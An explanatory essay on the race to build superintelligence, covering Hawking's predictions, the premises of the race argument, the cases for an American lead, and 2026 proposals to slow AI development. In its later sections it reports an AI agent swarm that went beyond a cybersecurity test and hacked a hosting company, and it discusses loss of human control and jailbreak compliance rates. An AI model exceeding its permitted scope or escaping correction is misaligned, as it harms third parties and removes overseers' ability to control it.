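# Must One Nation Be First to Build Superintelligent AI or Enhanced Humans?

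## What Hawking said, and the argument that one nation must be first

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018), the British physicist, predicted that someone would eventually create genetically enhanced humans, and that someone would create artificial intelligence (AI) that keeps improving itself until it outperforms people. Others argue that if someone is going to build such a technology anyway, a nation has no choice but to build it first. This is the race argument. Hawking made its first step for both technologies but did not conclude that a nation must build them first, which would require several further premises.

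Human enhancement means using genetics, drugs or devices to raise human abilities above the normal range, rather than to cure disease. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. This is a much higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Hawking usually just said "AI", but he worried about systems that surpass people, so his remarks apply mainly to superintelligence.

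### The two predictions

Hawking's prediction about enhanced humans made headlines in October 2018, when his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, was published seven months after his death. Reisinger (2018), in *Fortune*, picked out his phrase for what was coming, "self-designed evolution". Hawking had used nearly the same words more than twenty years earlier in a lecture, *Life in the Universe* (1996). The lecture may be older than its official date, since he mentions in it that astronomers had "just observed" a comet hitting Jupiter, which happened in July 1994.

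Much of the lecture is about how slow natural selection is. Hawking estimated that the useful information in human DNA changes by about one bit a year, while new books add information millions of times faster. People therefore still have the aggressive instincts of cave dwellers as they face modern dangers such as nuclear war, and he thought there was no time to wait for evolution to change those instincts. He expected people to rewrite their own DNA instead, starting with single-gene defects such as cystic fibrosis. Intelligence would be much harder to change because it probably depends on many genes, but he was sure that people would learn to modify both intelligence and aggression during the next century.

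Hawking also predicted that governments would pass laws against engineering humans, but that some people "won't be able to resist the temptation" to improve memory, resistance to disease and length of life. Unimproved humans would be unable to compete with improved ones, and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". *Stephen Hawking's last fear was rise of the superhuman* (2018) reproduces the slightly more cautious 2018 wording, in which laws will "probably" be passed.

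He gave more of his reasons in *Science in the Next Millennium*, a lecture at the White House in March 1998. He argued that governments would allow the genetic engineering of plants and animals because it pays, and that once the technique existed, someone was bound to try it on people. "Unless we have a totalitarian world order," he said, "someone will design improved humans somewhere." He thought enhancement could be prevented, but only by a very oppressive government.

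Whether he wanted it to happen is less clear. He told the White House audience that he was not advocating human genetic engineering, only saying that it was likely. But he added that the human race in a way needs to improve itself, to cope with a more complex world and to keep biological systems ahead of electronic ones. In a lecture, the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu (2010) quoted him as saying that "perhaps we must hope" for genetic engineering to make people wise and less aggressive. *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), a World Economic Forum summary of the 2018 book, describes him as "curiously enthusiastic" on the subject. In all of these remarks, the benefit he had in mind was the survival of the species.

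Hawking made the matching prediction about AI to the magazine *WIRED* in 2017. If people design computer viruses, he reasoned, then "someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself", and this would be a new form of life that outperforms humans. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'* gives that wording, but the version that dryriver (2017) posted on the technology forum Slashdot, in *I Fear AI May Replace Humans Altogether*, lacks the words "improves and". The omission matters because most of Hawking's fear rested on improvement. He had in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. He had told the BBC in 2014 that AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (World Economic Forum, 2014).

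The prediction compares AI to computer viruses, which so many people can write that it takes only one who is malicious or careless. The most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of compute (the computing power, mainly advanced chips, used to train and run AI). Far fewer people control that much, which matters a good deal for whether someone will build superintelligence in any case.

### What Hawking concluded

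Hawking drew a conclusion about research from the prediction about AI. On 1 May 2014, *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They mentioned an "IT arms race", but they meant the heavy commercial investment behind products such as self-driving cars and digital assistants.

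The four scientists wrote that in the short term the impact of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". This bears directly on the race argument, because if humans lose control of powerful AI systems, meaning they can no longer correct or stop them, it makes little difference which country's laboratory built them. The scientists complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and asked readers what they could do now to improve the odds.

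In January 2015 Hawking signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The signatories wanted research on making AI beneficial as well as capable, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This is close to what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. The signatories, who also included Demis Hassabis and the two other co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, did not ask for a halt to AI development, and they described the potential benefits of AI as huge.

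Hawking did want a halt in one area, weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, and in July 2015 he signed a second letter about them. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quotes the letter's main line, "Starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea". In the text that the Future of Life Institute published, the signatories pointed to chemists and biologists who had supported successful bans on chemical and biological weapons. A year later Hawking complained to the interviewer Larry King that such a race seemed to have begun. He said governments were designing planes and weapons with intelligent technologies, while projects that directly benefit people, such as better medical screening, seemed to have a lower priority. According to GeekWire's report of the interview,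 he also said that once machines can evolve themselves, nobody can predict whether their goals will match ours.

Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge on 19 October 2016. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* contains the transcript of his speech. He said powerful AI would be one or the other, and "we do not yet know which". He said this was why he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and he ended by calling the centre's research crucial to the future of the species. He listed "new ways for the few to oppress the many" among the dangers, which is about as close as he came to worrying about who would win, but he did not say who the few might be.

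Hawking's remarks in 2017 give even less support to the idea that one nation must be first. In a newspaper interview that March, he said that the world needed to identify threats such as AI sooner, and that this "might mean some form of world government". The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop a robot uprising* noted that he also worried such a government might become a tyranny. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists him among the signatories of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 guidelines from a conference in California. Under the last principle, anyone who develops superintelligence should be guided by ethical ideals that most people share, and should do it for "all humanity rather than one state or organization". This principle concerns whom superintelligence should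 serve, so a nation could still build it first and promise to serve everyone. But the fifth principle is that teams should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety, which is hard to combine with an all-out race.

Hawking did not call for one nation to be first in any of these lectures, articles, letters and speeches, or in the interview remarks that the press quoted. One of the two passages that come closest is in the *WIRED* interview, where he said that the genie was out of the bottle and that "we need to move forward on artificial intelligence development" while minding the dangers. Slashdot readers argued over whether this meant that people had no choice, and one replied that humans who are still in charge can decide to stop. Hawking named no country or rival, and "we" most naturally means humanity.

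The second passage does involve a race, which in both published versions is between humans and machines. In 2001 newspapers reported, from an interview with the German magazine *Focus*, that Hawking wanted people to use genetic engineering to stay ahead of computers. The Independent quoted him as saying "We should follow this road" if biological systems are to remain superior to electronic ones. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) printed his original comments, which differ. He had written that genetic engineering would be slow, because the effect of a change takes about 18 years to see, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He called it urgent to connect brains directly to computers.

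### The five premises

Someone who accepts Hawking's prediction can respond to it in several ways. Safety research is one, and so are defences, treaties and simply waiting. To single out getting there first, the race argument needs five premises:

1. Someone will build the technology. If one nation holds back, another government or company will do it anyway.
2. Whoever is first gains lasting dominance. In the strongest version the winner has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
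3. A rival is trying to be first, and its victory would be much worse than one's own.
4. Racing does not add more danger than it removes.
5. No agreement or threat would do better.

If all five premises are true, the nation must try to be first. The first premise is Hawking's, though his "someone" could be a private person with a laboratory, whereas the race argument is about states and the companies inside them. Without this premise, the technology might go unbuilt if the nation held back.

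The second premise makes coming second intolerable. Nations usually survive being late to an invention because they can copy it or buy it. The usual reason to expect AI to be different is recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months could grow if the leader's AI systems speed up its own research. Enhanced humans would give a nation an advantage much more slowly, since engineered children would still take about 18 years to grow up. Hawking did expect enhanced humans to leave everyone else behind, but he was thinking of a gap between people rather than between nations.

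Premise 3 combines a claim about what the rival is doing with a judgment about what it would do after winning, and both have to be correct. If a government would use superintelligence terribly but is not trying to build it, another nation has reason to keep watch but not yet to race, and a race might persuade that government to start.

Premise 4 is a comparison of dangers, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that if a nation holds back, there is a 50% chance that the rival gets there first, a 40% chance that the nation itself does, and a 10% chance that humans lose control. Suppose that racing changes these figures to 30%, 55% and 15%. Racing has then cut the chance of a rival victory by 20 percentage points and raised the chance of loss of control by 5. Let D stand for how much worse the rival's victory is than one's own, and L for how much worse loss of control is than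 one's own victory. Racing is the better choice only if

0.20 × D > 0.05 × L,

which means that L must be less than four times D. Somebody who thinks that loss of control would probably kill everyone, and that life in the rival's world would be bad but bearable, will put L far above that and reject the premise. Somebody who expects the rival to impose a permanent tyranny may accept it. So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about racing.

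The argument needs the fifth premise because a nation has options besides racing and holding back alone. Rivals might agree to stop together and check on each other, or one might deter the other by threatening to retaliate or to sabotage its project. If either option would work well enough, a nation could accept the first four premises and still have no need to race. Hawking never discussed the premises in this form, but he signed a call to ban autonomous weapons and wondered aloud about world government, so he would probably have contested the fifth.

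### Two meanings of "must"

The conclusion that a nation must be first can be a claim about its own interests. D then measures what the nation itself would lose if its rival won, such as its security, its wealth and its place in the world. Any country and its rival can both make this argument without contradiction, since each can have good reason to want to win. But it gives people in other countries no reason to help, or to hope for one winner over the other.

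The claim can also be a moral one that would persuade an impartial person, someone who gives everyone's welfare the same weight wherever they live. Then the rival's victory has to be worse for the world as a whole, for reasons that a fair-minded citizen of the rival country could in principle accept. It isn't enough that the rival would be in charge instead of us, but it might be enough that the rival would take away freedoms that people everywhere have an interest in keeping.

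The change of viewpoint also affects the fourth premise. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so an American planner who counted only American lives would leave out about 96% of the deaths in a catastrophe that killed everyone. People in countries with no AI project would bear that risk without having chosen it, and perhaps without sharing in the gains. On the fifth premise, an agreement could be bad for the leading nation, by leaving it weaker than a victory would, and still be good for the world. An impartial person might accept all five premises, but would then ask which country's victory would be best for everyone, and that might not be their own country's.

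## The case for a democracy getting there first

Most people who make the race argument today think a democracy's victory would be best for everyone. They mean the United States, usually leading an alliance, and the rival is China under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Two essays from 2024 shaped the current argument, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the other by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

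### Aschenbrenner and the survival of the free world

Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, begins with military power. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, and he expects them to make a century's worth of advances in military technology in less than ten years. He compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the Iraqi army was about as large as the American-led coalition's but its equipment was 20 to 30 years behind. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

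Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but China has them. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. This is the most speculative step in the essay, and much of the argument depends on it, because no country can dominate a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

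Aschenbrenner thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end, although all past dictatorships eventually did. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or join a coup. In his account, robots that obey a single leader would end that dependence, and AI systems would watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He considers a Chinese victory so harmful because he counts the harm to every later generation as well as to people alive now.

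His third premise is more cautious, because it is a forecast of Chinese behaviour. He thought in 2024 that American laboratories were well ahead and that the CCP had not yet recognised the importance of AGI, but he wanted the United States to plan on the assumption that it would. He also saw a clear way for China to catch up. It had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the whole United States possessed, so it could build bigger data centres, and it could steal algorithms, or even finished models, from poorly guarded American laboratories.

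Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because, if a few months' lead could settle everything, each side would be strongly tempted to break the treaty in secret and afraid that the other was doing so. He would have the United States offer China a deal only once America was clearly going to win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He also wants the United States to have a lead large enough to spend some of it on safety.

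### Amodei and the entente

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies build up AI quickly and deny authoritarian states the chips and chipmaking equipment they need. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), he called this an "entente" strategy and credited it to a draft from RAND, an American research organisation that works on defence. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the central passage, in which the coalition uses AI for "robust military superiority (the stick)". As the carrot, the coalition would offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries that agree to support its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that autocracies would eventually stop competing.

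Aschenbrenner's offer to China would leave its government in place, whereas the entente strategy is meant to eventually make China a democracy. That outcome is more attractive to anyone who cares about the Chinese people, but the CCP's leaders would have to give up power, so they have more reason to resist it.

Amodei's view of the military stakes is close to Aschenbrenner's. In another essay, reported in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compares a country without AI facing one that has it to medieval swordsmen facing marines. The idea of a democratic lead also has support outside the AI companies. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with its allies "to secure democratic advantage" in the most capable AI. But in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors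 in 2014, calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests. He adds that some people privately call it "crush China".

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic developed the case further in *2028* (May 2026). It begins by claiming that the political system in which people first build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, and so will help determine whose interests it serves. It then gives three reasons to fear a CCP lead.

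One is repression, and the argument is much like Aschenbrenner's. Authoritarian governments have needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, which has limited how much they could repress. Powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications, and to China's exports of such technology to other autocracies. This is probably the best supported part of the paper, since it extends what the Chinese government is already doing.

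Another reason is military use. Anthropic says that when a new model can find weaknesses in software or coordinate a drone swarm, the government that controls it can field the ability "in weeks, not years". The evidence is better for software than for drones, which still have to be manufactured. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used these vulnerabilities to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed them.

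Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research in other fields, including semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. A country that led in AI would pull ahead in many other technologies that matter for national security. This supports the second premise even without the sudden victory Aschenbrenner describes. Anthropic thinks the word "race" is misleading because it suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest over how good each country's models are, how widely its own economy uses them, how far they spread abroad, and how well the country copes politically with the disruption.

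The paper then describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory makes a major advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and the United States can use its position to get Beijing to cooperate on safety and trade. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries, and Chinese hackers get further into essential systems around the world.

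China is not ahead on model capability in either scenario. Anthropic warns in its introduction to the paper of Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but Chinese models remain slightly weaker than American ones in the detailed scenario. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026, so the bad scenario would roughly continue that gap. The paper is therefore a case for preferring a large American lead to a small one, and it leaves open how bad a clear Chinese victory would be.

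Two of Anthropic's three policy proposals would slow China down. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. It also wants the government to act against "distillation attacks", in which a company uses fake accounts to collect the outputs of a rival's model and trains its own model on them. The third proposal is to promote American AI abroad. People can therefore accept much of Anthropic's case without thinking that their own country's laboratories should go as fast as possible.

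### The American government's version

Official American statements have more often called for speed. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In January 2025 *Axios* journalists who had spoken to senior Biden administration officials wrote that these officials judged every move by whether it would stop China getting there first (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

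The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. According to Transformer, the plan's first line states that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging states from regulating AI, and getting government departments, especially the Department of Defense, to buy more AI.

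In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* quotes him telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins," and reports that he suggested winning would itself help with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted some guardrails but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Trump warned in a social media post, described in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*, that additional guardrails could undermine the American lead. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had argued similarly that spring in a post quoted by Transformer, writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation but the United States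 set the global standard. Transformer also notes that Washington and Beijing were meanwhile considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

Trump did not explain what winning would mean, and neither he nor Bessent said why an American victory would be better for people in other countries. Their remarks make most sense as claims about the national interest. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, by contrast, are trying to persuade anyone who values freedom, in any country.

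### Winning as market share

David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning the AI race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack" rather than on China's. The stack is everything needed to provide AI, from chips and data storage to the models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of contest to a race to secure oil, and a contest for military supremacy to a race to build nuclear weapons.

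The two definitions lead to opposite policies on chips. People who expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power will want to keep advanced chips away from China. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the administration's shift from protecting America's advantage in chips to exploiting it through exports. By the end of 2025, the administration was willing to let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

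Market share gives a much weaker reason to be first to superintelligence. A company that loses customers can win them back, so on this argument a country could tolerate coming second. The argument makes sense if AGI is far away, and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. But if AI systems soon do most of the work of designing their successors, the number of countries that rent American data centres will matter less than what those systems can do. In September 2026, Sacks seemed fairly relaxed about the pace of development. Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*, a Greek news article, reports that he told the laboratories to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that a few months' lead decides everything, though he may have meant it as a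 taunt.

### Whether China could say the same

A Chinese official could make the whole argument with the countries swapped. Someone will build superintelligence, the official might say, and the Americans are plainly trying to, since their government has written that it is racing for global dominance. An American victory would leave China at the mercy of a hostile power, so China must be first. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

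Both officials can be right about their own country's interests. To favor one country, an impartial person needs a difference between the two governments that would matter to people in any country. Americans' preference for American values isn't enough, because the Chinese official presumably prefers Chinese ones.

Aschenbrenner has a better reply, which is that he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". Everyone is probably wrong about something important, and free societies can find out and change course through elections, open argument and competition. A dictator with superintelligence could make his mistakes permanent. A fair-minded Chinese citizen could accept this argument without thinking Americans are wiser or kinder, since it depends only on the chance that one's own side is mistaken. Anthropic's point about repression can also persuade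 that citizen, who would be among the first to live under that repression.

These replies show that the governments differ now, but the relevant comparison is between what each would become after winning. If AI lets a ruler do without human enforcers, it does so in the United States as well as in China. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. He writes that anyone who holds such power will find it hard to resist using it to crush dissent, but he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will be strong enough to prevent that. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes an American government that abuses its lead.

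The invented odds from the first section illustrate how much the moral case for an American victory depends on America staying free. In that example, racing lowered the chance of a rival victory from 50% to 30%, raised the chance of one's own victory from 40% to 55%, and raised the chance of losing control from 10% to 15%. Suppose a victorious China would become a permanent tyranny with 90% probability and a victorious America with 20%. Racing then lowers the total chance of tyranny by 15 percentage points, from 53% to 38%, but adds 5 points to the risk of losing control. If the American figure is 60%, racing lowers the total by only 9 points, from 69% to 60%, for the same added risk. A person who thinks losing control would be twice as bad as permanent tyranny should race if the American figure is 20% and hold back if it is 60%. So anyone who makes the moral case for an American victory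 also has a strong reason to care about courts, elections and limits on presidential power in the United States.

American voters can remove an American president, but Indians and Brazilians can't, however democratic the United States remains. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both promise to share the benefits, and Amodei would let more countries into the coalition, but nobody could make the United States keep those promises once it had a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries would have more reason to trust the promises if they held some of the power themselves, for example by controlling part of the coalition's compute. The case for democracy supports sharing power in this way at least as well as it supports an American monopoly.

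### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people who say America must win sell AI or the chips that run it. *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. The Transformer article draws on their research.

The earliest example involving AGI is from 2017, when Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against a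 Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with it as a reason for every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and by 2026 it reportedly managed over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

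Even when companies disagree over chip exports, their positions match their commercial interests. Nvidia, which would like to sell to China, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and says they copy its models, wants the exports stopped. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms".

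None of this shows the argument is wrong. People often invest in what they already believe, and Aschenbrenner's fund came after his essay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects similar statements from OpenAI and Google, concludes that the framing reflects real security concerns as well as commercial ones. The companies' interests also do not all favor the same policy. When Amodei and Altman asked for a slowdown, Sacks accused the laboratories of self-interest then too. The critics have backers as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and gave OpenAI $30 million.

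The commercial interests are a good reason to check which claims rest on a company's word alone. Outsiders can investigate surveillance in Xinjiang or count the chips that Huawei makes. A US government centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic's expectation that transformative AI will arrive by 2028 is harder to check, because much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies. Readers can also ask whether a policy would still make sense if a different company had proposed it. Better security against the theft of models clearly would, because Aschenbrenner's argument fails if China can copy whatever America builds. A copyright exemption for training data needs much more explanation.

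## The case for holding a lead in order to go slowly

Some people want the United States to stay ahead in AI so that it can slow down. A country that is a year ahead can use some of that year for safety work and still be first. This is one defense of the fourth premise, that racing does not add more danger than it removes. On this view, much of the danger comes from having no time to be careful, and a large lead provides that time.

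Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right, for example by putting extra work into alignment while AI systems were speeding up their own research. Amodei expressed a similar view in February 2025, when an interviewer from the newsletter ChinaTalk asked how someone who had warned about racing had come to support export controls on chips. He replied that "the two things aren't really opposed" and that he worried about a race in which the United States and China were equally matched.

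### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a country has a 12-month lead and wants to spend 6 months on safety before building anything more capable. If it pauses while its rival carries on, it still has a 6-month lead when it starts again. If its lead were only 3 months, the same pause would leave it 3 months behind. Its own system would be safer, but the rival would probably build superintelligence first.

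A country with a 12-month lead gains the same amount of time for safety whether it slows down or stops. If it goes at half speed, its rival catches up after 24 months. By then the country has made 12 months' worth of progress, so it has gained 12 months for safety, the size of its lead. It can gain more only if the rival slows down too. That could happen without an agreement if the rival depends on copying the leader, since it would have less to copy.

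How the country got its lead also matters. If it sped up its own work and reached dangerous capabilities six months sooner than it otherwise would have, spending six months of the lead on safety only restores the time it lost by speeding up. If it instead slowed its rival, for example by refusing to sell it chips, the six months are a real gain. This is probably the best reason for someone who worries about racing to support export controls.

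### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. By 12 September Amodei had decided that it was necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He uses "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress.

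He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. That autumn METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, found some evidence of the speed-up after Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

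Amodei's second reason is an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents went far beyond a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He accepts that it did little economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

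The most prominent earlier call for a pause was an open letter in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models are much more informative. He believes that if companies used an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, this would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

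Amodei has a point about experiments, but researchers are not the only people who need time. Governments could have used the years after 2023 to write laws and train inspectors, and companies to protect their models from theft. Anthropic was still doing this work in November 2026, when it reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei's reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown forever, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. His argument needs a deadline, which his fear about the next 6 to 12 months provides.

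The United States' lead is also too small to allow for the extra year or two. Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies kept going at full speed, a slowdown that gained one year would use up even a 12-month lead, and one that gained two years would leave the United States at least a year behind. So he needs a larger lead or a slower China, and his plan is meant to bring about both.

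### The three steps

The first step is to put independent evaluators, from METR for example, inside each company. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as the company's own risk assessors, so they could check whether it was following the safety practices it claimed to follow. They could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavorable. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for others.

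Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The access has also turned out to be narrower than Amodei promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the promise an excellent commitment but says the companies, which have trade secrets to protect, are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee.

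Evaluators can report that a company is going too fast, but they don't slow it down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that in September Anthropic committed only to letting others watch it, and made slowing down depend on other people.

The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This is the step that would use the American lead over China. If Anthropic stops for six months by itself, it falls behind OpenAI and Google, while the United States advances almost as fast as before. If they all stop together, none of them loses ground to the others, but the country's lead shrinks. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, so Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian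 AI company Cohere, called the idea "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how the co-founder would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons, and perhaps later agree to a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. He compares the speed limit to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thinks it is just about possible. He does not think American companies should slow down alone if Chinese ones are free to keep advancing. He expects the chip controls and protection against copying that Anthropic proposed in May to widen the American lead over the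 next three to five years, which would leave both sides more room to negotiate.

That timetable is hard to reconcile with his fears. If a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, a lead that takes three to five years to build will come too late for the first and most urgent part of the slowdown. For that part, the United States would have to draw on the 6-to-12-month lead it already has.

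### How others replied

Altman backed the essay the same day and promised to admit independent evaluators too. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, he had already said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But he disagreed with Amodei about the law, writing that companies did not need an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct, and recommended his company's proposal for an industry body that would set standards and test models.

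All three run companies that compete with Anthropic, so their agreement carries some weight, but it is easy to agree that everybody should slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and his reason was awkward for the others. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports him saying that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

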